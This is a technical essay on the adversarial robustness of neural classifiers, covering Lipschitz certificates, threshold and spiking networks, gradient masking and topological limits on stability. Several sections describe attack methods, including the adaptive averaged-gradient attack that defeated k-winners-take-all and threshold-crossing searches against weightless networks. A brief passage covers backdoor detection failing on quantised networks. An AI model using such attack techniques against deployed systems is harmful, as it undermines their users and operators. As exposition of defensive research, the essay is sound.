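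The same construction works for any connected road map. The three sums in the example always add up to zero, so the neurons can't all be on or all be off, but those two patterns cut no roads anyway, and every other pattern occurs. A program that quickly computed exact Lipschitz constants, even just for networks with one hidden layer, would therefore also solve maximum cut quickly. Maximum cut is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

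NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out upper bounds much tighter than the product. Luo and colleagues survey several families of such bounds, including methods that relax the on/off choices into an easier optimisation problem. The bound must not be too low, though. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way of computing a layer's largest stretch, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large, and rounding errors can have the same effect.

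### Does an accurate classifier have to be steep?

Sometimes the training data force the function to be steep. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two training images of different classes are very close together, any classifier that fits both has a large Lipschitz constant near them. Suppose the images are 2r apart, and the score must be at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. The score then changes by at least 2 over a distance of 2r, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/r.

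The converse is more encouraging. Suppose that images from classes A and B are always at least 2r apart. Let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image in A, let d_B(x) be the distance to the nearest image in B, and define

f(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x)) / (2r).

Moving x changes d_A and d_B each by at most the distance moved, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 2/(2r), or 1/r. At an image in A, d_A is zero and d_B is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. At an image in B, f is at most −1. The sign of f therefore classifies every image correctly, and the certificate guarantees a radius of 1/(1/r), which is r. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for both images in a pair exactly 2r apart, because the boundary has to pass between them.

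A ReLU network can compute this function exactly if we measure distance by the largest change to any pixel and the two classes contain finitely many images. In that case, f is built from absolute values, maxima and minima, so it is continuous and piecewise linear, and ReLU networks can compute all such functions.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in real image datasets and found that the classes are separated. If the closest pair of images from different classes differed by 0.2 in the pixel where they differ most, for example, r would be 0.1 and a constant of 10 would be enough. They conclude that there is no inherent tradeoff between robustness and accuracy on these datasets. They attribute the tradeoff seen in practice to the training methods, which either fail to keep the function locally flat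 enough or do not generalise well enough to new images.

This argument shows that a good function exists, but not that anyone can learn it. If A contained every possible cat image and B every possible dog image, f would be excellent, but nobody has those sets. With only the training images in A and B, f labels a new photograph by its nearest neighbour in pixel values, which is a poor way to recognise objects.

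Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a case where this gap is very wide. Each input consists of a corner of a hypercube (a string of two-valued coordinates) and one further coordinate whose sign gives the label. A learner can get perfect accuracy by reading the last coordinate, and a perfectly robust classifier also exists. But if the last coordinate is so small that a permitted perturbation can reverse its sign, a robust classifier has to determine the label from the corner instead. If the corners' labels follow no pattern, a learner can't infer the labels of unseen corners from those it has seen, and 30 two-valued coordinates give over a billion corners.

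### Stable networks that training does not find

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that, for certain classification problems, every network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, although networks of variable size can be both accurate and stable. They argue that this is why extensive research has not eliminated adversarial examples.

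In these problems the true label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁, and alternates in ever narrower stripes. In one version, the label is 0 when x₁ is between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on towards zero. Each stripe contains one possible data point, whose second coordinate, x₂, is 0 if its label is 0 and a tiny number δ if its label is 1.

A network can classify every training and test point correctly by computing x₂/δ and ignoring the stripes. Such a network is easy to fool, because changing x₂ by δ reverses its answer without changing the true label.

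Any other network of the same size has the same problem. Once the attacker has removed the information in x₂, only x₁ is left, and the labels alternate along a line. A ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of linear pieces on that line. With enough data points, one piece has to cover several alternations, but a straight line can cross the halfway value only once, so the network misclassifies some of the points. A larger network, with enough pieces to follow every alternation in the sample, classifies them all correctly.

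The proof looks sound to me, but its assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of practical image classification. First, it requires an enormous amount of data for the size of the network. For one hidden layer of N₁ neurons, the number of training and test points must exceed a constant times (N₁ + 1)^1.5, and the proof's constant is about four million. Ten neurons therefore require about 144 million points. Two layers of 100 neurons require about four trillion, since the widths multiply. A much smaller constant might be enough, but practical image classifiers usually have many more neurons and much less data.

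The stripes also leave no fixed gap between the classes. As the sample grows, it includes points from narrower stripes, and the radius for which Bastounis and colleagues guarantee stability shrinks with the fourth power of the sample size. For the ten-neuron example, with the data split evenly and a failure probability of one half, it is about 10⁻⁵⁹. This is how their theorem and the result of Yang and colleagues can both be true: Yang and colleagues rely on a gap that these problems do not have. (The larger network does resist the attack on x₂, which it ignores.)

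Finally, "training does not find them" means that the stable network is too large to be among the candidates, because the network's size is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Even a perfect training algorithm would miss it. In practice, though, engineers often choose a larger network when they have more data.

The cause of the failure probably does carry over. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including one that a tiny perturbation can erase. Using a sturdier feature does not in itself raise an ordinary accuracy score.

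### Fitting a jump drives the weights to infinity

The network that computes x₂/δ needs a weight of 1/δ, which grows without limit as δ approaches 0. At δ = 0, no network of that size can fit enough of the data. Something similar happens whenever we train a continuous network to match a function with a jump.

The step function on an interval of length one around zero jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A function with Lipschitz constant K needs a distance of at least 1/K to climb from 0 to 1. Its average error is smallest when the climb is centred on the jump, which leaves two triangles of error with a total area of 1/(4K). K therefore has to be at least 250 for an average error below 0.001, and at least 250,000 for one below one millionth. The worst error, right beside the jump, is at least one half for any K.

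A network of fixed size can only become steeper by using larger weights. It can bring the average error as close to zero as we like, as the ramp does when k grows, but it can't reach zero because the limit is discontinuous. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove a general version of this result for all the common activation functions. If the weights stayed bounded while the error approached its lowest possible value, some of the networks would converge to one that attains this value. No network attains it for a target such as the step function, so the weights must grow without bound.

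The same is provably true of training on samples. If the target has no best approximation among networks of the chosen size, the networks' weights tend to infinity as the number of samples grows and the squared error approaches its lowest possible value.

A classification task doesn't necessarily require a jump. If there is a gap between the classes, the network's output can change gradually across it, because there are no data there to fit. Training pushes the weights towards infinity when data with different labels lie right up against the boundary. Weights can also grow because scaling up all the scores of a network that is already correct lowers the usual classification loss. This makes the function steeper without moving the boundary.

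### Networks with a built-in limit

We can fix L in advance instead of measuring it after training. Brau and colleagues review ten years of work on networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the layer constants is also at most 1. A weight matrix that only rotates or reflects its input meets the per-layer limit because it preserves every distance.

There are three ways to impose the limit. A penalty during training can push the weights towards such matrices, but usually only gets them close. A formula can convert any weights into permitted ones before the network uses them. The optimiser can also restrict its steps so that the weights never leave the permitted set.

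The limit alone doesn't help if the margins are tiny, so the training loss has to penalize small margins. A simple choice is max(0, √2·ε − m), where m is the margin of the correct label. This loss is zero only when the certificate covers a radius of at least ε.

Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 restricts the functions a network can compute, which might rule out good classifiers. Under this limit, the two-neuron network from earlier can compute only half of |x|. But a layer that adds its input back to its output can compute x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and still has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that networks with this kind of layer can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on any closed and bounded region.

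Their main limit in practice seems to be learning. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. Training settings that raise it at large radii tend to lower ordinary accuracy. One recent design, LipNeXt (2026), extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. Adding generated images to the training data has raised certified accuracy by as much as eight percentage points.

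The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still comes from networks without a built-in limit. Brau and colleagues report 74% for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure comes from testing known attacks, so it is not a guarantee. The network's developers estimate that approaching the ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used.

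Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy for networks with a built-in limit. If that rate held, another twenty points would take sixteen times as many images.

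## What changes when neurons switch by a threshold?

When neurons switch by a threshold, the network's scores can jump. No finite Lipschitz constant exists across a jump, so the certificate m/L no longer works. In most such networks, though, the scores stay constant in some region around an input. Some researchers have hoped that these flat regions, or the jumps between them, would prevent attacks.

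Threshold neurons are older than ReLU. *Discontinuous Neural Networks and Discontinuity Learning* (Della Santa and Pieraccini, 2023) traces them to 1940s models of biological neurons. Researchers later dropped the step function because training relies on the slope, which is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Thresholds are still used where memory and power are scarce. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) describes binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Each value takes up one bit, so these networks suit small devices.

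### Activations that jump

| Activation | Output | Between jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 or 1 | constant |
| Sign | −1 or 1 | constant |
| Quantised | the nearest of a fixed list of levels | constant |
| k-winners-take-all | the k largest values in a layer, with the rest set to 0 | linear |
| Spiking neuron | the time at which the neuron fires | linear |

A quantised activation with levels 0.25 apart rounds 0.37 to 0.25 and 0.38 to 0.5. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette treat step, sign and quantised activations as staircase functions, which are piecewise linear functions of one variable where each piece is either flat or has the same fixed slope. This definition also covers ReLU, so a staircase function can be continuous.

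k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, looks at a whole layer at once. If a layer produces 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0 and k is 1, the next layer receives (3.0, 0, 0). Raising the second value by 0.2 changes this to (0, 3.1, 0). The largest value has only moved from 3.0 to 3.1, and a layer that passed on just the maximum would be continuous, but here the winner's position matters too. (Some large language models choose which parts of the network to run in a similar way.)

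A spiking neuron's output is the time at which it fires. *Expressivity of Spiking Neural Networks* (Singh, Fono and Kutyniok, 2023) studies a model in which each incoming spike, from the moment it arrives, raises or lowers the neuron's potential at a constant rate equal to the connection's weight. The neuron fires once, when the potential first reaches a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and three spikes have weights 1, −2 and 2. The first arrives at time 0 and the third at time 2. If the second arrives at time 1 or later, the neuron fires at time 1, because the potential has already reached the threshold. If the second arrives at time 0.99, the potential peaks at 0.99 and falls to −0.02 by time 2, when the third spike makes it rise again. The neuron then fires at time 3.02. Moving the second spike from time 1 to time 0.99 therefore delays the output by about two units. This can't happen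 if all the weights are positive, because the potential never falls. Singh and colleagues prove that networks of these neurons are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks, but may be discontinuous.

### Why step networks are piecewise constant

A first hidden layer of N step neurons outputs a list of N zeros and ones. The inputs that produce the same list form a cell, so there are at most 2^N cells. Everything after the first layer depends only on the list, so the network is constant on each cell. The same is true of sign neurons, which output −1 instead of 0.

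Adding layers to a step network does not create more cells. Later neurons in a ReLU network add new borders, but in a step network they can only give different cells the same value. A step network with two inputs and sixty first-layer neurons has at most 1,831 cells, however many layers follow.

Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, prove the converse, that two hidden layers of step neurons are enough to compute every piecewise constant function exactly, provided that its pieces have flat sides. The first layer tests which side of each flat surface the input is on. Each neuron in the second layer switches on only if the input passes every test for one particular piece. For a triangle, the neuron adds up three test results and switches on if the sum is above 2.5. The output layer multiplies each second-layer neuron's output by the function's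 value on that neuron's piece.

One hidden layer is enough for functions of one input but not for all functions of two or more inputs. In a one-layer network with two inputs, crossing the line where a neuron switches changes the output by that neuron's output weight, and by the same amount everywhere along the line. A function that is 1 inside a triangle and 0 outside changes value across the triangle's sides but not across their extensions, so no such network can compute it.

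Khalife and colleagues called their result surprising because researchers then believed that ReLU networks needed more than two hidden layers. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues have since disproved that belief.

The size of the network depends on whether it must be right on the borders between pieces. For a function with ten pieces, 56 step neurons are enough if the network may be wrong on the borders. If it must be right there too, about 2,200 are enough for a function with two inputs.

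### A sign network with three neurons

We can reuse the three lines from the earlier ReLU example and put a sign neuron on each:

score(x, y) = sign(x) + sign(y) + sign(x + y − 1).

Here sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 otherwise. The label is A if the score is positive and B if it is negative, so the label is a majority vote of the neurons' outputs. The lines cut the plane into seven cells, and the score in each cell is −3, −1, 1 or 3.

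At (0.3, 0.4), the first two neurons give 1 and the third gives −1, so the score is 1 and the label is A. The lines are 0.3, 0.4 and about 0.21 away, so no change smaller than 0.21 affects the score. These distances come from the same formula as for the borders in a ReLU network.

At a border, an arbitrarily small change in the input can change the score. If y is 0.4, the score is −1 at x = 0 and 1 at any small positive x. Moving x from 0 to one millionth changes the score by two million times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as the move gets smaller. The score therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant L by which to divide the margin.

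The distance to the nearest border is still a certified radius, though it is often smaller than the true robustness radius. The nearest border to (0.3, 0.4) is the diagonal, but crossing it raises the score to 3 without changing the label. The label changes only at x = 0, so the robustness radius is 0.3.

Counting how many borders a change to the input could cross can give a better certificate. At (0.8, 0.9), all three neurons output 1, so the score is 3. Their borders are about 0.49, 0.8 and 0.9 away. Flipping one neuron only lowers the score to 1, so the input must cross at least two borders to change the label. This guarantees a radius of 0.8, which is the exact distance at which the label can change. Using only the nearest border would guarantee 0.49.

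The same calculation works for deep sign networks because all their borders come from the first layer. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) uses this structure to check whether a patch of uniform colour can change a digit's label, starting from the breakpoints of the first hidden layer. But when the first layer is wide, almost every input is close to some border, and a verifier has to work out which combinations of flips are possible.

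### Training when the gradient is zero

A neuron that outputs sign(w·x), with w = −0.2 and x = 1, outputs −1. If the target is 1, the squared error is 4. Increasing w slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves w unchanged.

The usual remedy is a substitute gradient, also called a surrogate gradient. The network still computes its output with the sign function, but training calculates slopes as if sign had a different slope near zero, such as 1. In the example, the substitute slope of the error is 2 × (−1 − 1) × 1 × 1 = −4. A training step that subtracts 0.1 times this slope moves w from −0.2 to 0.2, and the neuron now outputs 1. The substitute isn't the network's actual gradient, and it works only if it usually points in a useful direction. Researchers are still looking for better substitute gradients for training binary networks, as in *SURGE*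 (2026).

One alternative, from Della Santa and Pieraccini, is to keep a continuous activation and add a step of adjustable height. The output changes with the height whenever the step is on, so ordinary training can learn how large the jump should be. Khalife and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best weights without gradients. Its running time is polynomial in the number of data points, but the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of first-layer neurons. With two inputs and three first-layer neurons, a thousand data points give a factor of 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸.

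k-WTA networks need no substitute because their slopes between jumps are not zero. The jumps could still disrupt training, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, found that the loss changes mostly smoothly as the weights change. They argue that in a wide layer different training examples use nearly separate sets of neurons, so a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few examples at a time.

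### Jumps as a defence

Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the output to jump as the input changes, so that adversarial examples might be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their defence replaces ReLU throughout the network with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which typically keeps the largest 10% of values in each layer. They prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the direction of the input almost always changes which neurons are kept. An attacker who follows the gradient soon crosses a jump, and the gradient before the jump is of little use for predicting the output after it.

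They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.031, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. One of their attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and moves the image back if it exceeds the permitted change. They also combined k-WTA with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.

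| Training | Activation | Accuracy without attack | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, 10% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, 10% | 78.9% | 50.7% |

Xiao and colleagues knew that earlier defences that hid the gradient had failed. They argued that k-WTA was different because it destroys the gradient, and because any smooth approximation of it would accumulate errors from layer to layer. They also tried transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for another network. These did less damage than PGD, leaving the ordinarily trained k-WTA network with 62.6% accuracy.

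Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-evaluated the defence using its released code. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the score margin along a random direction from an image. Within a change of 0.1%, the margin stayed roughly level, jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again.

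The gradient describes only one of these plateaus, so at each step they estimated the average slope over a larger neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the permitted change. The small jumps largely cancelled out in the average, leaving a usable direction. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

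So the adversarial examples were there all along. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. This makes sense because adversarial training needs an attack that finds the network's weak points. If jumps make that attack fail, the network trains on harmless images and learns little about the ones that fool it.

The results of the transfer attacks were not good evidence of robustness either. Such attacks work well only if the network used to create them is very similar to the target, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best typically succeed less than half the time.

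### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network look more robust than it is, because attacks that rely on the gradient get a useless one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made the problem widely known before k-WTA appeared. Gradient masking caused by rounding or other non-smooth steps is called shattered gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which rounding any undefended network's final scores very finely removes the useful gradient but leaves the adversarial examples. Suppose the score margin along some direction is 1 − 20x, so the label changes at x = 0.05. Rounding the margin to the nearest 0.01 moves this decision boundary by only 0.00025, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't move. An attacker can still recover the slope of −20 by comparing the margin at x = −0.01, which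 is 1.2, with the margin at x = 0.01, which is 0.8.

Athalye and colleagues' method for attacking networks with shattered gradients is close to how sign networks are trained. The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. A substitute gradient good enough for training is a natural starting point for an attack, which makes threshold neurons less likely to hide a network's weaknesses.

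But the substitute that works best for training may not work best for an attack. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tried seven substitutes against spiking networks and found that the choice strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) called earlier evaluations naive because they had reused the training substitute. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) tries several substitutes on each image until an attack succeeds, and adds an attack that needs no gradient.

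Gradient masking can also happen in networks without jumps. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary image classifiers that read marks on ballots. These networks were so confident that computer arithmetic wasn't precise enough to calculate the gradients correctly. Changing the attack's loss function avoided the problem.

### What recent tests found

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give little support to the idea that jumps make a network more robust, but they show that flat regions can help if they are wide and the data lie well inside them.

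Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, tested classifiers that apply thresholds to the input itself. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.7 becomes the bits 1110. The classifier splits the bits into groups. For each class, it looks up each group in a memory that records whether that pattern occurred in the class's training images. It then picks the class with the most matches.

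If no pixel can cross a threshold, the label can't change. If some can, we can count the possible changes as we did in the sign network. For example, if two pixels are 0.34 and 0.74 and each can change by up to 0.07, only the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.8 are within reach, so at most two groups can change. Each group can remove one match from the leading class and add one to a rival, so the lead can shrink by at most four, and a lead of five is safe.

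On MNIST digits, random noise did almost nothing to the version with four thresholds per pixel. Noise with a straight-line length of 3, as long as brightening every pixel by about 0.11, reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.8%. Coutinho and colleagues then used a search that moves one pixel at a time just across a threshold and observes the scores. Within the same length of 3, the search fooled the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. (They tried 200 images.)

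The attack's success rate fell from 95% with six thresholds per pixel to 60% with one, while ordinary accuracy varied by only half a percentage point. The position of the thresholds mattered even more. A related design places them where the training data are densest. If a pixel's average is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.05, all four thresholds lie between 0.75 and 0.85, so a change of 0.1 can flip every bit. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each pixel cut this design's accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%, which is about chance. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else unchanged, accuracy under the same noise was 94.3%.

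Transfer attacks alone would have made the network look more robust than it was. With one threshold per pixel, examples that fooled a smooth imitation of the network fooled the network itself only 4% to 9% of the time. Part of that resistance was real, because these attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.15, and only 2.9% of pixels were close enough to the threshold for that to push them across. The search could concentrate all of its allowed change on a few pixels, and it succeeded far more often.

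Networks with 8-bit numbers have much finer steps. *AERIAL* (2026) attacked networks that read brain-wave recordings. Under attack, the original 32-bit network was 22.8% accurate, and two 8-bit versions were 22.6% and 22.5% accurate. Attacks made for the 32-bit network worked almost equally well on the 8-bit versions, reducing their accuracy to 22.8% and 22.7%. Quantisation had neither strengthened the network nor masked its gradients.

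We would expect this from a staircase function with small steps. Rounding to levels a distance s apart moves any number by at most s/2, so if two inputs to an activation differ by d, the rounded values differ by at most d + s. The rounded function has no Lipschitz constant, but over distances much larger than s it is about as steep as the function it approximates.

Some evidence points the other way. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that Costa and colleagues found 8-bit networks on small devices more robust to some attacks than their full-precision versions, but objects that they only reused attacks designed for ordinary networks. Those attacks used scores or labels, so a zero gradient cannot fully explain the result. But an attack that compares the scores of two nearly identical inputs can still fail if both are on the same step. A convincing test would need attacks that account for the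 size of the steps.

*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) found small changes to programming prompts that defeated a language model but not its quantised versions. The paper suggests that quantised weights create natural thresholds that protect the model, but it seems to confuse weights with activations. Rounding the weights of a ReLU network gives another ReLU network, whose scores are still continuous in the input. A threshold on the weights can protect against small changes to the weights, but editing the prompt doesn't change them.

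Flat stretches can also hinder defenders. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested methods for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger by following gradients, was the only method that worked on the full-precision networks, but it failed on the 8-bit versions.

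## Can a classifier that returns a label be continuous?

A classifier that returns a label can be continuous only if it gives every input the same label. Suppose it labels one image "cat" and another "dog", and we fade the cat into the dog. The mixture at stage t is

(1 − t)·cat + t·dog, with t running from 0 to 1.

Let t* be the stage up to which the label stays "cat". If the mixture at t* is still labelled "cat", then other labels occur after it, as close to t* as we like. If it has another label, then the mixtures just before it are labelled "cat". In both cases, an arbitrarily small change to the mixture at t* can change its label, so the mixture's robustness radius is zero and the classifier is discontinuous there.

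In general, a continuous map from a connected space to a finite set of labels is constant. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty parts such that every point has a small ball around it containing only points from its own part. If a classifier's label were continuous, every input would have a ball around it with a single label, because a label cannot change by a small amount. If some inputs were labelled "cat" and others were not, these two groups would therefore split the space in this way, which is impossible if the space is connected.

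This proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it covers ReLU, sigmoid and threshold networks, as well as the step in which a language model turns its scores into the next token (a piece of text).

A similar limit applies to digital images, even though they are not a connected space, because each pixel has only 256 brightness levels. We can turn any MNIST digit into any other by changing one pixel by one level at a time, which takes at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps. If the first and last images have different labels, at least one step changes the label. So every classifier that uses more than one label gives different labels to some pair of images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel. No useful classifier can therefore be robust at every input, even to the smallest change that an image file can record.

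### Is instability a necessary result of the task?

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, use this theorem to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. They assume that a classifier gives each image the same single label every time, from a finite list. They also need the space of images to be connected. (Their main text says "compact", which isn't enough. The numbers from −1 to −0.1 together with those from 0.1 to 1 form a compact set, and labelling them by their sign is continuous.) If the classifier uses at least two labels, then somewhere an arbitrarily small change flips the label, which they call formal instability.

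To conclude that adversarial examples exist, we also need to know that the decision boundary passes close to images we care about, which the theorem doesn't show. Suppose a classifier answers "day" if the average pixel brightness is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. The boundary then consists of images whose average is exactly 0.5. With 784 pixels, changing the average by a moves an image a straight-line distance of at least 28a. If every daytime photograph in the collection has an average of 0.9 and every night-time one an average of 0.1, they are all 11.2 away from the boundary, and an attacker would have to change the pixels by an average of 0.4 to reach it.

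Turnbull and Čevora accept part of this. They distinguish formal instability from instability under perceptible changes, and say that neither is a problem if the unstable region is small. They argue that this region becomes small as image resolution increases. A shifted, reflected or rotated cat is still a cat, so for each image near the boundary there are many others that are also near it. But the volume of a small ball shrinks so quickly as the number of pixels grows that, in their view, the unstable share of the image space tends to zero. They recommend higher resolution as one remedy.

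I don't think this follows, because a boundary has infinitely many points, and the balls around them can together cover a substantial share of the space. The day-and-night classifier gives the same answer when we reflect or rotate an image, or shift it with the pixels wrapping around at the edges. Yet if we choose every pixel at random, about 27% of images lie within 0.1 of its boundary, whether they have a thousand pixels or a billion. As the number of pixels d grows, the typical gap between the average and 0.5 shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but the distance needed to change the average by a given amount grows in proportion to √d, so the two effects cancel. Random pixels look like television static, though, so we can't infer much about photographs from how close these images are to the boundary.

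They also argue that even simple filters can create regions where different labels are densely mixed. They pick four points on the diagonal x + y = 1, with x equal to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. They then colour each point of a square according to which of the four is nearest, measuring distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, and get a speckled pattern. But in large parts of the square, the nearest points are exactly tied. From (0.1, 0.2), for example, all four distances are 0.7. With exact arithmetic and a fixed rule for ties, the tied area around this point would have a single colour, so rounding errors probably cause the speckles.

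Szegedy and colleagues' attacks succeeded on every image they tried, so the decision boundaries of those networks were close to the data. The theorem doesn't explain this closeness, which was a property of those particular networks.

### Robustness on the data only

The simplest solution is to require robustness only at inputs the classifier will actually receive. If there is a gap between the classes, the data do not form a connected space, and the decision boundary can run through the gap. The classifier built earlier from distances to the two classes places its boundary there. Yang and colleagues found such gaps in real image datasets.

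Classes that are separated by a gap in a dataset may not be separated in the world. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, point out that the smallest distance between classes will probably shrink as we collect more data. Someone could write a series of digits that gradually turn from a 4 into a 9. Turnbull and Čevora mention photographs that contain both a cat and a dog. If such inputs count as data, the boundary between classes has to go through them.

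### Abstaining near the boundary

A classifier can also abstain instead of returning a label. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an "abstain" output to a network. The network returns an ordinary label only if the Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of ε. Two inputs within ε of each other therefore never get conflicting labels. If one is certified as "cat", then "cat" also has the highest score at the other, so the network can only return "cat" or abstain there.

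For example, let the input x be a number between 0 and 1, with a score of x for A and 1 − x for B. The score margin, |2x − 1|, changes by at most twice the distance moved. For ε = 0.1, the classifier answers only when the margin is above 0.2, so it abstains from 0.4 to 0.6. If no data lie in that range, it never has to abstain, but with uniformly distributed data it abstains on 20% of inputs. A loose Lipschitz bound makes it abstain more often. If we only knew that the constant was at most 20, the classifier would need a margin above 2 and would always abstain.

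The theorem still holds, because "abstain" is a third answer and the output jumps at 0.4 and 0.6. A tiny change can turn A into "abstain" but not into B. That may be good enough for a medical scan, since a doctor can take another look. But an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working would be satisfied with an abstention.

### Returning a set of labels

Instead of abstaining, the classifier can return {A} on one side of the boundary, {B} on the other and {A, B} on the boundary itself. This classifier is continuous in the sense used in domain theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with partial information. There, a smaller set is a more precise answer, and continuity requires that a small enough change to the input never adds a label. Moving off the boundary can narrow {A, B} to {A}, which does not contradict the earlier answer. The theorem about connected spaces doesn't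 apply, because it uses a definition of continuity under which every change of answer is a jump.

We can repair any classifier in this way by returning, at each input, every label that occurs arbitrarily close to it. Since there are only finitely many labels, some ball around the input contains no others, so a small enough change to the input can't add a label.

*A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) applies domain theory to slopes rather than labels. Its generalised gradient can be a set, so at ReLU's kink it is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same analysis therefore works for networks with and without kinks.

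Inputs rarely fall exactly on the boundary, so in practice a more useful classifier would return every label that a change to the input of size ε or smaller could produce. Any two inputs within ε of each other would then have at least one label in common. Such a set can be more helpful than an abstention, since "pedestrian or cyclist" is enough to determine that a car should brake.

### Buridan's principle

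Sometimes a system has to choose within a limited time. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in *Buridan's Principle*, which he wrote in 1984 and published in 2012, that continuous physical devices can't always do this. The name comes from the story of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the donkey starts at position x, where 0 is the left bale and 1 is the right bale. If its position an hour later depends continuously on x, and a donkey that starts at a bale stays there, then the final position takes every value from 0 to 1 as x varies. So some starting point leaves the donkey still between the bales after an hour, and the same is true for any other time limit. A device that depends continuously on a continuous input therefore can't guarantee a choice between two separate outcomes within a fixed time.

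An electronic switch is more likely to settle if it has more time. Suppose it starts some distance from its balance point, and this distance doubles every nanosecond until it reaches 1. After 30 nanoseconds, the switch is still unsettled only if it started less than about a billionth from the balance point. Plotted against its starting position, its state at that time is a continuous ramp with a slope of about a billion.

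A classifier on a digital computer avoids this problem because its inputs are already digital, and comparing two stored numbers takes a bounded time. The problem occurs instead in the circuits that convert the sensor's voltages into bits, where engineers allow enough time to make failure extremely unlikely. Abstaining doesn't solve the problem for a continuous device, because whether to abstain is also a discrete decision.

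### Class stability

Every useful classifier on a connected space has an infinite Lipschitz constant, so the constant can't tell a good one from a bad one. Liu and Hansen therefore introduced class stability, the average robustness radius. (They add up the radius over the whole input space instead of averaging it over the data. With uniform data on an interval of length one, the two are the same.)

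If the only boundary is at 1/2, the radius at x is |x − 1/2|. For inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the radius ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25.

Now divide the same interval into ten equal parts with alternating labels. In each of the eight inner parts, the nearest boundary is between 0 and 0.05 away, or 0.025 on average. In the two outer parts, only one end is a boundary, so the average is 0.05. The class stability is

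0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03.

Neither classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the one with a single boundary is much more stable. A perturbation of 0.05 can change its label for 10% of inputs, compared with 90% for the classifier that divides the inputs into ten parts.

Class stability is only an average, though. A classifier with a radius of 0.5 on half of its data and almost zero on the other half also scores about 0.25, and an attacker would choose inputs from the fragile half.

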